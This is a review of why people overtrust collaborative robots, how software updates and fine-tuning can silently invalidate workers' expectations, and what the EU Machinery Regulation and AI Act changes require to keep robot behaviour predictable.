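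People also defer to robots whose reliability they cannot check. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 people a rapid series of images and asked them to remember whether a target held enemies or civilians. A robot that had told them it could be wrong then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed 58% of their answers, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. The people who changed their answers had been less confident initially. Participants never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover that the robot's advice was random.

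Other studies differ on how long an error lowers trust. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) reports that when a robot that bathed people in bed began making errors, younger adults lost some trust in it, but regained that trust while the errors continued. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), people who had seen five or more errors had lower trust after the experiment.

Trust ratings may predict behavior poorly. Pagliarani and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Salem and colleagues in which people rated a visibly faulty home robot less reliable but still carried out its irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests.

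### Appearance and routine

People start forming expectations of a robot before it moves. Pagliarani and colleagues note that people quickly infer a robot's abilities from its looks, and that fiction has taught them to associate large eyes and soft features with kindness. Liu and colleagues write in *Humanoid Factors* that a humanlike form leads people to attribute understanding and social skills to a robot that may lack them. If an arm at the bench had a camera on a head that turned toward the worker, she might think it was watching her hands when it was only inspecting gears.

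In the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, appearance had a small effect. People deferred to a life-sized robot in the room about as much as to one on a screen, and trusted the most humanlike of several virtual robots only modestly more than the least humanlike. But the researchers tested trust in the robots' advice, and a humanlike body may do more to raise expectations about physical abilities.

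Experience can then add to the confidence that appearance created. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat at home for 28 days with a robot that fed it. Each day, they could go on an entertaining safari or take a dull drive to check on the cat. The robot worked until the fourth week, then failed three days in a row. By the end of the third week, average trust had risen from 5.0 to 7.8 out of 10, and checks had fallen from 3.2 to 2.3 a week. In the end, 58% of the imaginary cats died. People might check more often on a real cat, but the pattern fits what happens at work. The review *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration* reports that operators who trust a robot more give it more tasks and supervise it less. In *Filtering Touch*, an ethnography that covers a glass factory,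 operators said that the prospect of touching the hot machines was "daunting" at first, but the fear wore off over the years.

Uneventful use is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a failure has never occurred in *n* trials, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). A worker who has taken 1,000 tools from the gripper without trouble can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. At 400 handovers a shift, a 0.3% rate would mean about one failure per shift. This bound holds only if the conditions and the robot stay the same.

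Repeated exposure may not always make people more comfortable. In *Integrating Perceptions*, Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025) simulated a medical evacuation with 61 people. A mobile robot carried 31 of them as casualties while the other 30 watched as bystanders. The researchers fitted a safety index, *x*^*ρ*, to each person's ratings, where *x* runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the distance left over after braking, and *ρ* describes the person. A lower *ρ* means the person feels safer at the same distance. The average *ρ* was 0.29 for casualties and 0.97 for bystanders, which at *x* = 0.5 would give indices of 0.82 and 0.51.

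People who rated the robot as more predictable also had higher safety scores, with correlations of 0.49 for bystanders and 0.54 for casualties. Pandey and colleagues conclude that predictable behaviour increases perceived safety. But they varied the robot's speed and whether a person steered it, not its predictability, so feeling safe may instead lead people to judge a robot as more predictable.

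They also conclude that repeated exposure lowered casualties' perceived safety, because their average index fell from 0.88 on the first trial to 0.83 on the second. But the casualties' own safety ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5. The index includes measured distance and speed, so it could fall for reasons unrelated to how people felt. The ratings are more direct evidence, and they suggest that people were getting used to the robot, as they did in the experiment by Tusseyeva and colleagues.

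### When an update makes a correct belief wrong

A worker whose mental model of a robot was right can also come to over-trust it if the robot changes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. It is 95% accurate, and she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the remaining errors now involve elderly patients, so some of her decisions may be worse than before.

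The same could happen at the bench. Suppose a learned policy makes the arm pause when it detects a hand in the tray. This pause is part of the arm's ordinary program, separate from its safeguards. Engineers retrain the policy and test both versions on the same 1,000 cases:

| Hand in the tray | Tests | Old version pauses | New version pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 500 | 450 | 495 |
| Gloved | 200 | 200 | 170 |
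| Partly hidden | 300 | 150 | 255 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 920 (92%) |

The worker wears gloves and has learned, correctly, that the arm always pauses for her. After the update, it fails to pause 15% of the time. She could not predict this from her experience, and the engineers may announce the update as an improvement.

Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a *compatibility score*:

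*C* = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

If the 30 gloved hands are the only new failures, *C* = 770/800 ≈ 0.96. Like overall accuracy, this score is an average, so it doesn't show that all 30 new failures occur where the worker is most confident. The researchers also define a stricter condition, under which an update is *locally compatible* with a person's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the old version was right and the person trusted it. The bench update fails this test because of the gloved hands.

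In one experiment, online workers judged whether objects were defective with the help of an AI assistant that was right 80% of the time. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. A worker could also have the computer find the right answer, which earned nothing. Accepting every answer would also earn nothing on average, so people could make money only by learning where the assistant failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the assistant's accuracy to 85%. Teams did better if the update introduced no new errors. If the errors moved to other objects, teams did worse than those whose assistant had not changed.

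These participants relearned the assistant's limits through mistakes that cost them a few cents each. A worker at the bench who relearns a robot's limits the same way might be hit. The experiment involved no robot, but it isolates the effect well because the team did worse even though the assistant had become more accurate.

Ordinary retraining does little to prevent such changes. Bansal and colleagues trained one program on 200 examples and another on 5,000. One type of model improved from 0.68 to 0.77 on a standard measure of accuracy when predicting hospital deaths, but its compatibility score was only 0.40.

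### Generalist robots and humanoids

Developers of generalist robots usually train one large policy on many tasks, then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further for a particular job. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports that a policy fine-tuned on picking up objects lost the ability to put them down, with a success rate of 0%. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) similarly reports that, in a simulator, a policy got steadily worse at other tasks as it improved at its new one. A humanoid with this fault would violate an expectation that its human shape encourages, because a person who learns to pick up objects does not forget how to put them down.

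Averages can hide such changes in learned policies too. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested the effect of changing the camera view mid-task. One policy's overall success rate barely moved, because 66 cases that had succeeded now failed and 67 that had failed now succeeded. The camera changed here rather than the policy, but comparing two versions of a policy by success rate alone could miss as many changed outcomes.

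Updates may also become more frequent. Liu and colleagues argue that humanoids will have to fine-tune their models continually to acquire humanlike skills. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) studies a robot arm that resumes training during a task whenever its software detects a change in its surroundings. This saves reprogramming, but the arm's behaviour could change within a single day.

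Sinha and colleagues consider it an open question whether large robot models can produce predictable motion. They also ask how far further training can improve safety without weakening the models' general abilities. They recommend evaluating the models continuously instead of testing them once before release.

The evidence on fine-tuning comes from simulators and laboratory robots, so it cannot show how often an update surprises someone at work. Pagliarani and colleagues say it is largely untested whether the appealing designs of current home robots will hold up through their first year of use. Injury records would help only if they included the software version and the date of the last update, which claim descriptions of one to three sentences, like those in Ohio, are unlikely to mention.

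### Showing limits and announcing changes

A robot can reduce over-trust by showing through its motion what it cannot do. If a housing is too heavy, the arm could raise it slightly, lower it and draw back, so that the worker does not mistake the failed lift for a pause. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend such motion and cite a 2018 study of how to generate it. This works only for limits that the robot can detect, so it cannot warn a worker that the arm has failed to notice a gloved hand.

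They also propose structured first sessions in which people experience a robot's limits before they use it alone. They note that drivers of partly automated cars now tend to discover the cars' limits by watching them fail. But seeing a failure may not be enough. In the cat experiment, half the participants first saw a video of the robot preparing food badly. Their initial trust was 3.5, compared with 6.5 for people who saw it succeed. After a week of flawless feeding, trust had risen to 6.8 and 7.6 respectively, and the video had no significant effect on how often people checked.

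What people learn by correcting mistakes may last longer. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2026) showed people incorrect demonstrations of a robot's behavior and had them correct the actions to match what the robot would really do. The findings suggest that this exercise, together with explaining their predictions aloud, helped people remember the robot's policy. At the bench, a trainer could show a video in which the arm pauses for a half-hidden hand and ask the worker to identify the mistake. But this tests what the worker knows about the robot, and the cat experiment suggests that such knowledge may not change what people do after weeks without trouble.

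After an update, the worker needs to know what has changed. A notice reading "Improved hand detection" would be true of the new version in the table, but it would make her more confident when she should be more cautious. "The arm may no longer pause for gloved hands" is more useful. Bansal and colleagues suggest that explanations like this could accompany partly compatible updates, but their experiment did not test any. Even an honest notice could increase the trust of a worker who already relies on the arm too much. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality*, 84% of participants said they trusted a robot more when it admitted its errors. For such a worker, the notice needs to change where she puts her hands, and a higher trust rating would not show that it had.

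### Updates that preserve what people rely on

Engineers can also avoid some changes in the first place. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors to the quantity that training minimizes:

new loss = *L* + *λD*

*L* is the usual penalty for errors, and *D* is the same penalty counted only on cases that the old version got right. With *λ* = 2, an error on one of those cases counts three times as much as any other error. In the paper's tests on predictions of crime, hospital deaths and loan defaults, developers could make an update considerably more compatible with little loss of accuracy. Beyond a certain point, further gains in compatibility brought larger losses of accuracy.

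Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, improved this trade-off by adapting the penalty to individual users. The improvement averaged about 20% but reached 300% for some users. Personalised versions would create a new problem at a shared bench. A colleague who takes over the shift might face an arm that behaves as someone else expects, so she would need to know which version was running.

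For robot policies, *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* describes a form of rehearsal. The robot attempts various tasks before fine-tuning, and developers mix recordings of these attempts with the new expert demonstrations. Adding these recordings raised the success rate from 65% to 90% for picking up cubes and from 40% to 90% for inserting a gear with two arms. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* proposes combining the policy's parameters from before and after fine-tuning.

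These methods preserve the robot's ability to complete a task, but workers rely on more than that. An arm could still put down every part successfully while approaching from a new side. A penalty also makes new errors less likely without ruling them out. For behaviour that keeps a worker's hand out of danger, a stricter rule would be to reject any update that does worse than the old version on any of a fixed set of tests, even if its average score is higher.

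### Measuring the gap between belief and ability

To find out whether such remedies work, Pagliarani and colleagues propose asking people to estimate a robot's limits and subtracting the values that tests find. The sign of the difference shows whether they overestimate or underestimate the robot. Suppose the worker at the bench describes the old version perfectly, and the engineers compare her answers with tests of the new one:

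| Hand in the tray | How often she says the arm pauses | How often it pauses in tests | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 90% | 99% | −9 |
| Gloved | 100% | 85% | +15 |
| Partly hidden | 50% | 85% | −35 |

The average gap is about −10 points, so she looks too cautious even though she is dangerously overconfident about gloved hands. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore recommend reporting overestimates and underestimates separately. For limits where a lower number is better, such as stopping distance, the engineers should reverse the subtraction so that a positive gap always means the robot is worse than she believes.

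They would also record what people do in the same session, including how often they intervene, pull back or avoid the robot unnecessarily. Comparing the two kinds of record can help in choosing a remedy. If the worker says the arm always pauses for gloves and leaves her hand in the tray, correcting her belief may help. If she knows that the arm fails to pause 15% of the time and leaves her hand there anyway, perhaps because she is behind schedule, explaining it again will probably do little, and a guard or a slower pace of work would make more sense.

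The method is a proposal, and testing a robot's limits accurately takes a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that an arm will fail to pause in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts, engineers would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. Each update changes the arm, so a company that retrains it every week might never finish testing one version before the next replaces it.

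## Whether shared expectations add to safety: the argument and its objections

When a robot arm's safeguards work, an expectation mismatch may cost the worker at the bench no more than a fright. Shared expectations add to safety only if they prevent injuries that the safeguards would let through. The case that they do has five premises:

1. Safeguards limit harm only as long as people behave within certain assumptions.
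2. What people do near a robot depends on what they expect it to do.
3. People with accurate expectations do dangerous things less often.
4. Designers can produce accurate expectations and keep them accurate.
5. Safeguards do not already provide the resulting gain, and bolder behavior does not cancel it.

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) argued that people who work together must be able to predict each other, and that the same condition applies to a machine working with them. Skilled teams become predictable through long experience together, while organizations with high staff turnover rely on written procedures. The paper's examples come mostly from armies and cockpits, and it is mainly about coordination rather than injury.

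In *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) applied the idea to physical safety. When a robot works behind a fence, engineers only have to show that the fence keeps people out, which is usually much easier than showing that the robot itself is safe. A robotic co-worker cannot be fenced off, and people interpret its movements as they would a colleague's. Someone who hands over a bowl slowly may be warning that the soup is hot, or may be reluctant to let go, and a robot that slows down for a different reason gives the same impression. Eder and colleagues concluded that a robot must meet people's "innate expectations" to achieve high levels of safety. They acknowledge that their position paper raises more questions than it answers.

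Pagliarani and colleagues give the fullest recent version of the argument. They suggest that unclear modes and poorly communicated hazards may lead people to put their hands in the wrong place or enter a workspace at the wrong time. Signals that prevent this would complement mechanical safeguards, not replace them. The evidence for the five premises has to come from other work.

### What safeguards leave uncovered

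The premise about safeguards has the strongest support. Separation distances, force limits and interlocks all rest on assumptions about how people behave. Certifying a robot's hardware does not remove these assumptions, because the certificate cannot cover the task, layout and people at a particular site, as Manjunath, Kranz and colleagues point out in *Taxonomy for Early Safety Analysis of Human-Robot Interaction* (2025). They list synchronization errors, in which the person or the robot moves before the other has finished a step, as hazards alongside sensor errors and electrical faults. The list helps engineers look for problems early in a design, but it does not show how often each hazard hurts someone.

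An engineer could object that a weak assumption should be fixed with a better safeguard, since a safeguard designed for the worst case works whatever the worker believes. This is correct, so where a safeguard's assumptions hold, a more accurate mental model may save time and spare the worker some frights, but it prevents no injuries.

However, a worst-case calculation accounts for how people move but not for what they do to the safeguard itself, such as taping down an interlock switch or resetting a cell with someone still inside. Full worst-case protection also reduces production too much for most work close to a robot, and the less restrictive method of Thumm and colleagues still relied on accurate tracking of the person and an assumed top speed. The premise therefore holds for the installations people work in, even if an ideal safeguard would make it false.

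### From expectation to action

Expectations clearly influence what people do. For example, the dancer who thought she was watching a routine test drew in her arms only when the robot did something she didn't expect.

But people also act against what they know. The die-casting operator in Michigan entered the robot's work area despite his colleagues' warnings, and a worker who is behind schedule may reach in even though she knows the arm can start moving. Better information about the robot does little to protect people in such cases.

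The claim that accurate expectations make dangerous actions rarer is plausible, but it has much less evidence behind it. The most direct support is the chair experiment by Macciò and colleagues, a small study in which people had fewer collisions when a hologram showed them the robot's next movement. Other studies mostly measured how quickly people guessed a goal, how smoothly they worked or how safe they felt, which leaves the claim largely untested.

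Nancy Cooke, the psychologist who warned that a whole team can be wrong together, developed a theory with her colleagues that raises a deeper objection. In this theory, called interactive team cognition, a team's thinking consists more of what its members do and communicate than of the knowledge they share. If that is right, designers should work on the exchanges between the person and the robot instead of trying to make their mental models match.

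An example from Klein and colleagues supports her. During an army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. Although the whole staff could see the display, the brigade commander could not tell whether one officer had noticed the event, so he called the officer to make sure.

A similar exchange would work at the bench. Manjunath and colleagues include among their measures against collisions a button that the worker presses when she has finished a step, before the robot moves. The arm's controller then no longer has to predict how long she will take to fasten a bolt. For steps that last several seconds, the button is probably better than any model of her habits.

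The button still depends on a small shared model. She has to know that the arm will wait for the signal, and that pressing the button means "my hands are clear" and not just "the bolt is tight". Once the arm is moving toward her hand, they also have no time for an exchange. In the quarter of a second before she can react, her safety depends on where she has already put her hand, and so partly on what she expected.

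### Producing expectations and keeping them accurate

Experiments on legible motion and cross-training suggest that designers can produce accurate expectations in a laboratory, but keeping them accurate is harder. Klein and colleagues noted the irony that the more a robot adapts to its operator's working style, the harder the operator may find it to predict. The operator may then be reluctant to adapt in return.

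Robots that learn from demonstration have a related problem. Eder and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a person's demonstration. It achieved the same result with quite different hand movements, because its grip and hand structure differed from the person's. A safety assessment of the demonstrated movement may therefore not apply to the learned one. The demonstrator may also be overconfident, since she has reason to think she knows exactly how the robot will move.

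The paper suggests doing part of the safety assessment while the robot is working. A monitoring program would check each action against a formal statement of the safety requirements and block any action that broke them. This is in one respect easier than checking the whole design in advance, because the program has to examine only what the robot is doing now, not everything it might ever do. But the monitor would control the robot without updating the worker's beliefs. It could keep a retrained arm within its speed limit, for example, and still let it approach her from a side she had never seen it use.

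Signals that would update a person's beliefs about the robot have drawbacks. Klein and colleagues point out that coordination takes time and energy, and that alarms with fixed thresholds usually sound too early or too late. The person's confidence in the robot can also grow while the robot gets worse. Pagliarani and colleagues mention hardware that wears out during months of uneventful use, when the person beside it has less and less reason to doubt it.

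### A belief has no reliability rating

Safety engineers can object that they cannot rate the reliability of a belief. The designer of a protective stop can support its performance level with data on the components, but nobody can do this for a worker's belief that a motionless arm may start. Showing that she is very rarely wrong would take thousands of entries into the robot's work area. By then she would have more experience and the arm's program might have changed. The result also would not apply to her replacement.

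The staff's understanding of a robot has no performance level, which is a good reason not to weaken a safeguard because of it, but not a reason to ignore what they believe. Warning signs and training have no performance level either, and companies use them because they expect some benefit. Engineers can also rate part of a signal. They can calculate how often a lamp would fail to light while the motors have power, but not how often the worker will look at it.

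### Whether the robot has to be a teammate

Some researchers think the language of teamwork is itself a hazard. In 2007, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass questioned whether robots could be teammates at all, since robots lack much of what people rely on in each other. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers to describe machines as powerful tools under human control. The language of teamwork could put the worker at the bench at risk if it leads her to expect the arm to wait for her as a colleague would.

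Klein and colleagues accept much of this. They wrote in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into the kind of agreement people make when they work together, and that future machines might at best resemble a young child or a novice. They also explain that the metaphor can mislead because people often predict what a colleague will do by asking what they would do in the same position, and this usually fails with a machine.

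The five premises require only that people can predict the robot, so they do not depend on the team metaphor. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) use the language of teams in *How to make automated systems team players*, but the two properties they ask for would suit any tool, including a crane. Users should be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it.

The metaphor matters in practice when designers give a robot human features. Eder and colleagues note that if a robot has a head and eyes, people will expect it to look toward a source of danger. A designer can program the head to do this, but if the robot cannot detect dangers reliably, it would be safer to leave the head off, because a worker may assume nothing is wrong when the head does not turn.

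### The ranking of protective measures

ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, ranks the ways to reduce a risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, legally requires manufacturers to follow a similar ranking. They must first remove hazards or reduce risks through design. They must then add protective measures, such as guards, for the risks that remain. They may turn to informing users only after these two steps, telling them about any remaining risks and any training or protective equipment they need.

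This ranking seems to put shared expectations last because they are beliefs, which people acquire through information and training. But a designer can also change the robot so that people form fewer false beliefs, or so that false beliefs matter less.

| Measure at the bench | Step in the ranking | What the worker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stays in Waiting until she presses start | Design | Keep her hand out of the tray when she presses start |
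| The arm always takes the same path to the tray | Design, arguably | Learn the path and remember it |
| A sensor stops the arm when a hand enters the tray | Protective measure | Nothing, if the sensor detects her hand in time |
| A lamp lights while the motors have power | Information | Look at the lamp and know what it means |
| A trainer explains the Waiting state | Information | Remember the explanation when she is in a hurry |

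The start button is the best of the measures that concern her expectations because it makes her false belief true. With the button, a motionless arm will stay still until she acts. A predictable path is also part of the robot's design, not just a form of training. However, it protects her only after she has learned it, and it does nothing for a visitor. A guard deserves its higher rank because it protects both her and a visitor from the first day. Designers should therefore consider predictable motion early, when the arm's path is still easy to change, but should not count it as a substitute for a guard.

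How far other measures may replace a guard is in dispute. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record a French paper on the revision of ISO 12100. The draft standard would allow alternatives where fixed and interlocking guards are impractical. This appears to conflict with the Machinery Regulation's requirement for physical barriers. Some participants argued that physical guards should not be the only way to comply, and the group broadly agreed that the draft needed improvement. The minutes do not mention predictable motion as one of the alternatives.

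### When confidence cancels the gain

Even if all this goes well, people who understand a robot better may go near it more often. Road safety researchers call this kind of response risk compensation. An invented example shows how much this effect could matter.

Suppose people reach into a robot's working area *N* times a year, and a fraction *p* of these entries rest on a wrong belief that makes the entry dangerous. A safeguard protects them unless it fails, which happens with probability *q*. The expected number of dangerous events per year is then

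*D* = *N* × *p* × *q*

| Case | Entries per year (*N*) | Made on a wrong belief (*p*) | Safeguard fails (*q*) | Dangerous events per year (*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Half as many wrong beliefs | 2,000 | 0.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Half as many wrong beliefs, but more entries | 5,000 | 0.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.025 |
| Starting beliefs, but people bypass the safeguard | 2,000 | 1% | 1 in 50 | 0.4 |

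Initially, 20 entries a year rest on a wrong belief, and the safeguard fails to cover one of them about once in 50 years. Halving the wrong beliefs reduces this to about once in 100 years. Across 1,000 similar robots, that would prevent 10 dangerous events a year, though the gain for one robot looks tiny. The safeguard was not already providing this benefit, because it would have failed in each of the prevented events.

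A safeguard that failed half as often would improve safety as much, and engineers could verify it more easily. If they can afford the better safeguard, the arithmetic is no reason to prefer improving shared expectations.

If confidence raises the number of entries to 5,000, the result is worse than at the start. The break-even number is 4,000, because doubling the entries cancels out halving the rate of wrong beliefs. An employer might still accept more entries to get more work done, but could not then claim that the robot had become safer.

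In the last case, the wrong belief also affects the safeguard. People who are sure that the robot is off see no point in the interlock and bypass it, so protection is weakest on just those entries where they need it. The expected number of dangerous events rises twentyfold, to one every two and a half years. The effect is large even if bypassing is uncommon. If only a tenth of the mistaken entries involved a bypass, the figure would be

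20 × (0.9 × 1/1,000 + 0.1 × 1/50) = 0.058

which is almost three times the starting figure. Correcting beliefs is also worth much more in these circumstances. When everyone who is mistaken bypasses the safeguard, halving the wrong beliefs prevents 0.2 events a year, compared with 0.01 when the safeguard is intact.

All these inputs are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the most important one here, which is how often workers reach toward a robot before and after they come to regard it as safe. The nearest evidence is indirect, such as the finding that people check on a robot less often as their trust in it grows.

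The chair experiment suggests the opposite, because people who saw the hologram helped the robot more often yet had fewer collisions. Their better predictions apparently prevented more collisions than the extra exposure caused, though one session cannot show what people would do after a year.

The difference may depend on what people learn. The hologram showed where the arm was about to go, while months without an accident only show that nothing has gone wrong yet. Pagliarani and colleagues observe that a person who underestimates a robot leaves some of its abilities unused, but one who overestimates it may come into unexpected contact with it. A program that teaches a worker when the arm fails to notice her hand could reduce both her wrong beliefs and how often she reaches in, while one that only makes her comfortable could increase both.

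### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

From 20 January 2027, the European Machinery Regulation will require that people be told what some machines are about to do. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive, and a correction moved its start date from 14 January. Robots placed on the market under the old directive before the regulation applies may remain on sale.

The duty is in Annex III, section 1.1.6, point (g). Where relevant, the manufacturer must adapt the machine to respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures or body movement. The machine must also inform operators, in a form they can understand, of its next actions and the reasons for them. This requirement comes close to describing the signals and explanations researchers have been testing.

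The duty covers only machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that are designed to work at varying levels of autonomy. An arm with a fixed program falls outside it, although the bench example shows that such an arm can mislead people too. The European Union's Machinery Regulation does not include "self-evolving" in its list of definitions, so it is unclear whether the term covers a learned policy that changes only when engineers retrain it. The term "operators" includes people who clean, maintain and repair a machine, but not someone who is only walking past.

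Section 1.1.6 is headed "Ergonomics", and its stated aim is to reduce discomfort, fatigue and stress. It does not specify how early a message must come or how manufacturers should test whether people understand it. A manufacturer could comply by installing a display that workers find reassuring, without showing that it keeps their hands out of danger. CEN-CENELEC's *Main changes between Annex I of machinery directive 2006/42/CE and Annex III* (2023) lists another addition, which requires manufacturers to adapt their measures against both contact and stress to spaces that people and machines share, whether or not they interact.

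Other rules in Annex III address surprise more directly and apply to every machine that has the relevant hazard. A machine must not start unexpectedly, and foreseeable human errors during operation must not lead to hazardous situations. In automatic mode, a machine may restart by itself after a stop only if doing so does not create a hazardous situation. An arm that leaves the Waiting state and hits a hand in the tray would break these rules even if its program never changed.

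The rules on starting also follow the ranking. The operator must be able to check from the controls that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. A manufacturer may rely on a warning signal only if neither is possible, and people must then have time to get out or prevent the start. These rules address the kind of reset that killed the 18-year-old who was cleaning a sensor inside a robot enclosure.

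In April 2026, the European Commission had not yet finished its non-binding guide to applying the regulation. It also had a study of machinery accidents under way. Participants at the April meeting wanted investigators to look for the root cause of each accident, specifically whether the machine was at fault. Investigators could then miss mismatched expectations, since a machine can work exactly as its designers intended and still surprise the person it injures.

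### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its own requirements for high-risk AI, which can include AI that performs a safety function in a machine, such as a vision system that stops an arm when it detects a person. Manufacturers of such systems therefore faced two overlapping sets of rules. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an EU law that amends the AI Act, removed the overlap by taking machinery off the list of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. Machinery is now on a list of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the main requirements have to come through machinery law.

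The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organization that follows occupational risks in Europe. The Commission must now add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for high-risk AI exist, manufacturers can follow the standards written for the AI Act. If they do, authorities will presume that their systems meet the regulation's requirements for high-risk AI.

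EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganize the obligations, not drop them, and adds that the result depends on what the Commission writes. The European Trade Union Confederation is more worried, and objects in an opinion article in Social Europe that the safeguards are left unsettled for two years and that standards cannot create a protection the law does not contain. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognize a colleague and keeps no record that could be used to find out why.

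The confederation is right that nobody yet knows how complete the transfer will be, but the delay is shorter than the two-year figure suggests. The European Union's Digital Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in products to 2 August 2028, and under the original timetable all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. In the meantime, from January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require self-evolving machines to stay within their defined task and movement space. It will also require software that makes safety decisions to record data about those decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

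The legal treatment of shared expectations depends largely on which AI systems count as safety components. The Digital Omnibus excludes systems intended solely for user assistance or convenience from its definition of a safety function. A manufacturer might describe a program that explains a robot arm's movements as user assistance. But a component also qualifies if its failure endangers people, and a worker could be endangered if the program wrongly displayed a message that the arm was off.

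The Commission has to carry over the AI Act's requirements on human oversight, among others. These include helping the people who oversee a high-risk system stay aware that they may rely on it too much. If the Commission keeps that provision, the Machinery Regulation will explicitly address over-trust, at least for AI that performs a safety function. The provision might still not cover the pause that the worker at the bench has learned to rely on, because that pause is part of the arm's ordinary program.
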